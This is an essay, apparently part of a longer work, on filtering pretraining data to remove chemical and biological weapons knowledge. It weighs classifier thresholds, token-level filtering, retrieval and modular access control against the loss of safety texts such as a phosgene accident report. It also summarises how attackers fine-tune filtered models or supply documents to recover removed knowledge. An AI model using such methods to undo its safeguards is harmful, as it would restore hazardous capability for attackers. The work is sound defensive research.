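Many filters begin with a keyword screen, which takes little enough computation to run on every document. Documents with few or none of the listed terms go straight into the training set. The rest go to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to score each text from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text that looks more hazardous. The developer picks a threshold and discards every document that scores above it.

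The CSB's report on the death at Belle would be hard for the classifier to judge. It explains how phosgene escaped and how it injured the worker, so it shares much of its vocabulary with a text on using the gas as a weapon. In an invented example, 1,000 documents about phosgene reach the classifier, 100 hazardous and 900 harmless, and the Belle report scores 0.20.

| Threshold | Hazardous texts missed | Harmless texts discarded | Share of discarded texts that were hazardous | Belle report |
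|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30 | 45 | 61% | kept |
| 0.10 | 5 | 300 | 24% | discarded |
| 0.01 | 1 | 600 | 14% | discarded |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 catches 25 more hazardous texts but also discards 255 more harmless ones, including the report. Lowering it one step further catches only four more hazardous texts and discards another 300 harmless ones. Recall is the share of hazardous texts that a filter catches, and precision is the share of discarded texts that are hazardous. In this example, the two steps together raise recall from 70 to 99 percent and lower precision from 61 to 14 percent.

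Filters that give higher scores to technical language probably remove detailed safety texts more often than vague ones. A developer who worries about missing even one recipe will set a low threshold for removal, which may exclude a technical report of an accident. The model might still learn about the accident from a newspaper story, which uses fewer technical terms and so scores lower. But the story may say only that a hose burst, and leave out that phosgene seeps through PTFE.

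### Filtering biology in *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter for biology by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on topics close to biological weapons, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. About 92 percent of the documents in the main training set passed the keyword screen, and the rest contained at least two of the terms.

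The strong filter discarded every document that failed the screen, which was 8.42 percent of documents in the main training phase and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase that used more scientific text. The weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it added a classifier that reduced the share discarded to 4.96 percent. The table gives the models' scores in percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent on the first three tests.

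| Training data | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. General ability barely changed, and the average rose slightly with the weak filter. In the final phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the discarded documents with documents that the keyword screen flagged but the classifier cleared, so the training data still included plenty of science. A developer filtering chemistry could use safety manuals as replacements in the same way.

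The results are less informative about knowledge closely related to the filtered material. O'Brien and colleagues tested benign biology knowledge with MMLU's high-school and college questions but left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap too much with the biothreat questions. Virology had the worst collateral loss in the 2024 unlearning results. The comparable subject for phosgene would be exposure and first aid, which school chemistry questions would not test.

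The filter also made many mistakes. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the keyword screen caught 98 percent of the target documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were targets. Even the weak filter discarded a news story about oil prices that mentioned Covid, the Wikipedia entry for a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code. O'Brien and colleagues chose to discard too much rather than too little, and set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105. At 0.5, the filter would have discarded 2.02 percent of the final-phase documents instead of 4.96 percent. They think better classifiers could prevent many of these mistakes. That seems right for unrelated pages such as the basketball entry, but it is less clear for an accident report, which does contain some of the facts the developer wants to remove.

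Filtering is much more secure than unlearning. The filtered models still scored low on biothreat questions after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant papers, over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. That is a strong reason to accept losing some safety texts when anyone can download a model's weights.

### Anthropic's experiment with chemical weapons material

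Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a classifier had screened the pretraining data. Their 2025 paper, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

At the threshold they preferred, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction, because guessing already scores 25:

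(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The filtered model showed no significant drop on any of the harmless tests, including MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. More aggressive filtering lowered chemistry and biology scores the most. So a careful filter can spare ordinary chemistry, at least when it removes only a third of what a weak model had learned. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so it's hard to know whether the same threshold would be useful for a much stronger one.

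Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on synthetic documents, using answers to WMDP questions as harmful examples and answers to MMLU science questions as harmless ones. A large model given written instructions scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1. Yet when they used it to double-check documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the language model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

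A classifier could also get credit on the synthetic test for flagging safety information about industrial chemicals. The largest category in WMDP-Chem covers the general properties of materials, which safety advice also uses, so flagging a plain explanation of how a toxic gas reacts with moisture could count as correct. Chen and colleagues reviewed samples of the text their filter flagged and judged that they matched the weapons information they wanted to remove, but they don't report how the filter treated accident reports or safety data sheets.

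### Filtering parts of documents

An accident report might contain two worrying paragraphs in a hundred pages. A filter that works on individual tokens could remove those and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this kind of filter by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping the related knowledge of biology. In one version, they replaced each medical token with a marker and never trained the model to predict it.

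On the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion weights, token filtering was far more effective at removing medical knowledge than discarding whole documents. An unfiltered model needed only one seven-thousandth of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about a thirtieth to match the document-filtered one. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not harm other subjects. For the same loss of medical knowledge, it also harmed biology less than document filtering did.

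The filtered models' answers to health questions were often incoherent, but some were fluent and false. One model said that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. As with unlearning, the person asking may be unable to tell that such an answer is wrong. Rathi and Radford found that training the models to decline medical questions was a partial remedy. The token-filtered model then declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals on other subjects. It seems to have learned to recognise unfamiliar material. This is encouraging for safety advice, because a refusal at least sends the nurse to another source.

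But the filtered models were poor at telling one removed subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. If a developer removed material on both treating phosgene exposure and using phosgene as a weapon, the model might decline both kinds of question without being able to tell them apart.

Other experiments found more damage to related subjects. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia without its biology articles. This made the models worse at predicting articles on chemistry, medicine and the environment as a group. Some of what a model learns about chemistry evidently comes from texts that a classifier would label as something else. A stricter filter that also dropped articles on those three subjects removed more of the models' biology knowledge, but did more harm to their knowledge of the three subjects.

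In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20 percent of the training text, and then used some of them as negative examples. Every 50 training steps, one step pushed the model to predict medical text badly. The table shows results for models with about a billion weights. "Loss" measures how low a probability the model gives to the correct answers to test questions, so a higher loss is worse. The third column is the second divided by the first, and the last shows how much medical text an attacker would need to undo the removal.

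| Method | Rise in medical loss | Rise in biology loss | Biology as share of medical | Tokens to undo, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 35% | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 33% | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 24% | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 14% | 2.09 |

Every method harmed biology, though less than it harmed medicine. Suppression had the best ratio at this size, but on the smallest models, with 113 million weights, it raised biology loss more than any other method. Differences between losses on separate tests are also only roughly comparable. Still, given these results, it is hard to argue that removal must also erase a fixed amount of neighbouring knowledge. The security gain also looks modest, since two million tokens is perhaps fifteen books.

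Medicine and biology are broad subjects, each with a great deal of text. How phosgene injures people and how to treat those injuries are much more closely related than medicine and biology are, and often appear in the same sentence, so even token filtering might not separate them.

### What developers say they filter

Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all said publicly that they filter training data for dangerous material, but O'Brien and colleagues note that none gives precise details of what it filtered, how much it removed or how it checked the result. OpenAI has said that it reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material when it trained gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025, with particular attention to biology. This shows that the filters used for a deployed model cover some chemical material, but not whether they would remove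 a page about a chlorine leak.

No developer appears to have published a definition that would settle the matter. Two research classifiers show how much definitions could differ, though both screen conversations, not training data. The instructions in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) mostly concern Schedule 1 chemicals, which would leave out phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and chlorine. The instructions in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) cover any toxic chemical linked to hostile use, but exempt industrial, medical, environmental and regulatory chemistry that gives no guidance for an attack. If applied to training data, either rule would keep the Belle report.

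If developers use similar rules for training data, critics of removal may be objecting to something developers aren't doing. Current chatbots may still have all their knowledge of industrial chemicals, but outsiders can't be sure, because a classifier can depart from its written rule and they can't inspect what it discarded. A developer could resolve much of the doubt by running its filter on the CSB's public reports and publishing how many it discards.

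### Reading the facts from a document

If a developer removes the facts about phosgene from a model, a clinic could still paste the CDC's page on it into the chat, or the chatbot could search for the page, much as a treatment protocol supplied what the Belle victim's physician needed. If this works reliably, losing the facts hardly matters.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models can use facts supplied in a document. They asked the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each drawn from the abstract of a biology paper, once without the abstract and once with it. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. The filtered models could still understand text about the facts that filtering had removed.

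That is good evidence for the reply, but every abstract in the test contained the answer, and the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had read it. A nurse might face a harder case, with one document that calls for eight hours of observation after phosgene exposure and another that calls for 48. Choosing between them takes some understanding of dose and symptoms, which a single page may not supply.

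An attacker can also supply documents, so O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text. The combined models resisted answering even when given the abstract. If a developer applied this method to phosgene, a hospital could end up with a chatbot that can neither recall the treatment nor use a page that describes it. Whether this happened would depend on which texts the developer used for circuit breaking. Either way, a developer can't rely on documents to restore the missing knowledge while also blocking the model from using them.

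Real safety assistants already depend on documents. *HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that searches 65,107 safety records from the US Department of Energy and uses GPT-4o to warn people planning hazardous work. On 100 questions about past incidents, its answers were 75.3 percent correct with the best search model and 60.1 percent with the worst. Only the search model, which matches questions to passages, was changed, so a capable language model can still give bad advice if its search tool is poor.

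In a separate test on five work plans, 92 percent of the best version's top five results were relevant. These made up only about a quarter of the relevant records, mainly because five results can't cover a list of nearly twenty. When GPT-4 graded 20 of the finished reports, it gave them 5 out of 5 for accuracy but 3 for completeness and 3 for being specific to the job. One model's grading of another's work is weak evidence, but it is plausible that documents keep an assistant from making things up and do less to help it notice what it has missed. The system used GPT-4o, which had its own chemical knowledge, so the results don't show how a filtered model would do.

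A plant would need to supply documents even to a model trained on unfiltered data. In their review of safety engineering, Gangopadhyay and colleagues found that 15 of the 90 papers relied mainly on retrieving documents. They argue for this approach because the important evidence about a device is often private and changes with each version. A chlorine plant's piping diagram is also often private and changes with each version. This supports using documents to supply the facts that filtering removes, since consulting them is worthwhile anyway.

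A document can't help if neither the user nor the model knows to look for it. Suppose a welder with a cough doesn't mention phosgene. A model that has lost the link between solvents and phosgene has no reason to ask about degreasing. It might search for "cough after welding", find a page on metal fume fever, a common and usually mild illness, and tell him to rest at home, even though the right page exists and the model could have understood it.

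The chance of a good answer is roughly a product:

chance someone looks × chance the search finds the right page × chance the model reads it correctly

If the three are 60, 90 and 90 percent, the result is about 49 percent. Even perfect reading would raise it only to 54 percent. Developers could do more by having the chatbot search a safety library whenever someone describes symptoms after work, even if they don't name a chemical. That would help with the welder, but only if the library connects welding with solvents in words the search can match.

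Giving a filtered model open web search restores, for every user, whatever removed material is available online. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker with a search tool could find this material without a model, so the model adds less. A curated library of public safety guidance would be safer, because it could include the CDC's advice and the Emergency Response Guidebook while leaving out synthesis.

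A developer that puts the delay before phosgene's symptoms in a document library open to every user has decided that the public may have that fact, so it has little reason to filter it out of the training data. Such a library is useful for restoring facts that a crude filter removed by accident and for keeping exposure limits up to date, but it can't hide a fact from attackers while showing it to everyone else. It also doesn't help someone running an open-weight model offline unless they have already downloaded the library.

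### Complete models for vetted users

A developer could instead give the full knowledge only to people it has vetted. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive documents in a database that the model can open for trusted users. The developer could also train two models, but this is very expensive for the largest systems.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get several versions from one training run. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. For an input h, a layer that normally computes core(h) instead computes:

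output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

Each m is 1 if the user is allowed access to that subject and 0 if not. During training, text on virology always updates the virology module but updates the general weights only some of the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. Setting the virology m to 0 then removes that knowledge. With four subjects, the developer gets 16 combinations.

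Roland and colleagues ran tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language, using models with up to 5 billion weights. Switching a module off worked about as well as never training on the subject, and general performance stayed close to normal. They did not test chemistry, and they measured how well the models predicted text rather than the quality of their advice. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same work, says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. It adds that some knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

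With GRAM, someone would still have to decide whether a borderline document like the Belle report belongs in the core or in a module. But a mistake would do less harm, because a hospital with full access would still have whatever the public version lost.

Access by application helps only the hospitals that have applied. A large phosgene producer has safety staff, lawyers and probably a contract with an AI company, but a village waterworks may have one operator who also repairs the roads. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems and nearly 30,000 fire departments, and most of the fire departments are staffed largely by volunteers. Checking that many organisations and keeping track of who joins and leaves would take a lot of administrative work. If the checks were easy to pass, an attacker could join a small department or pretend to run one, but strict checks would be most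 likely to exclude the places with the fewest experts.

Poison centres and state emergency agencies could hold the access on behalf of small organisations, which would telephone them. This would work for a fire crew that knows it has a chlorine leak, and the crew should probably be calling such a centre anyway. It wouldn't help the welder, who has no employer account and doesn't know he has been exposed to anything. He can only get the useful facts if they are in the version everyone gets. A developer could include them by restricting only synthesis, procurement and evasion, and training the general weights on exposure and first aid.
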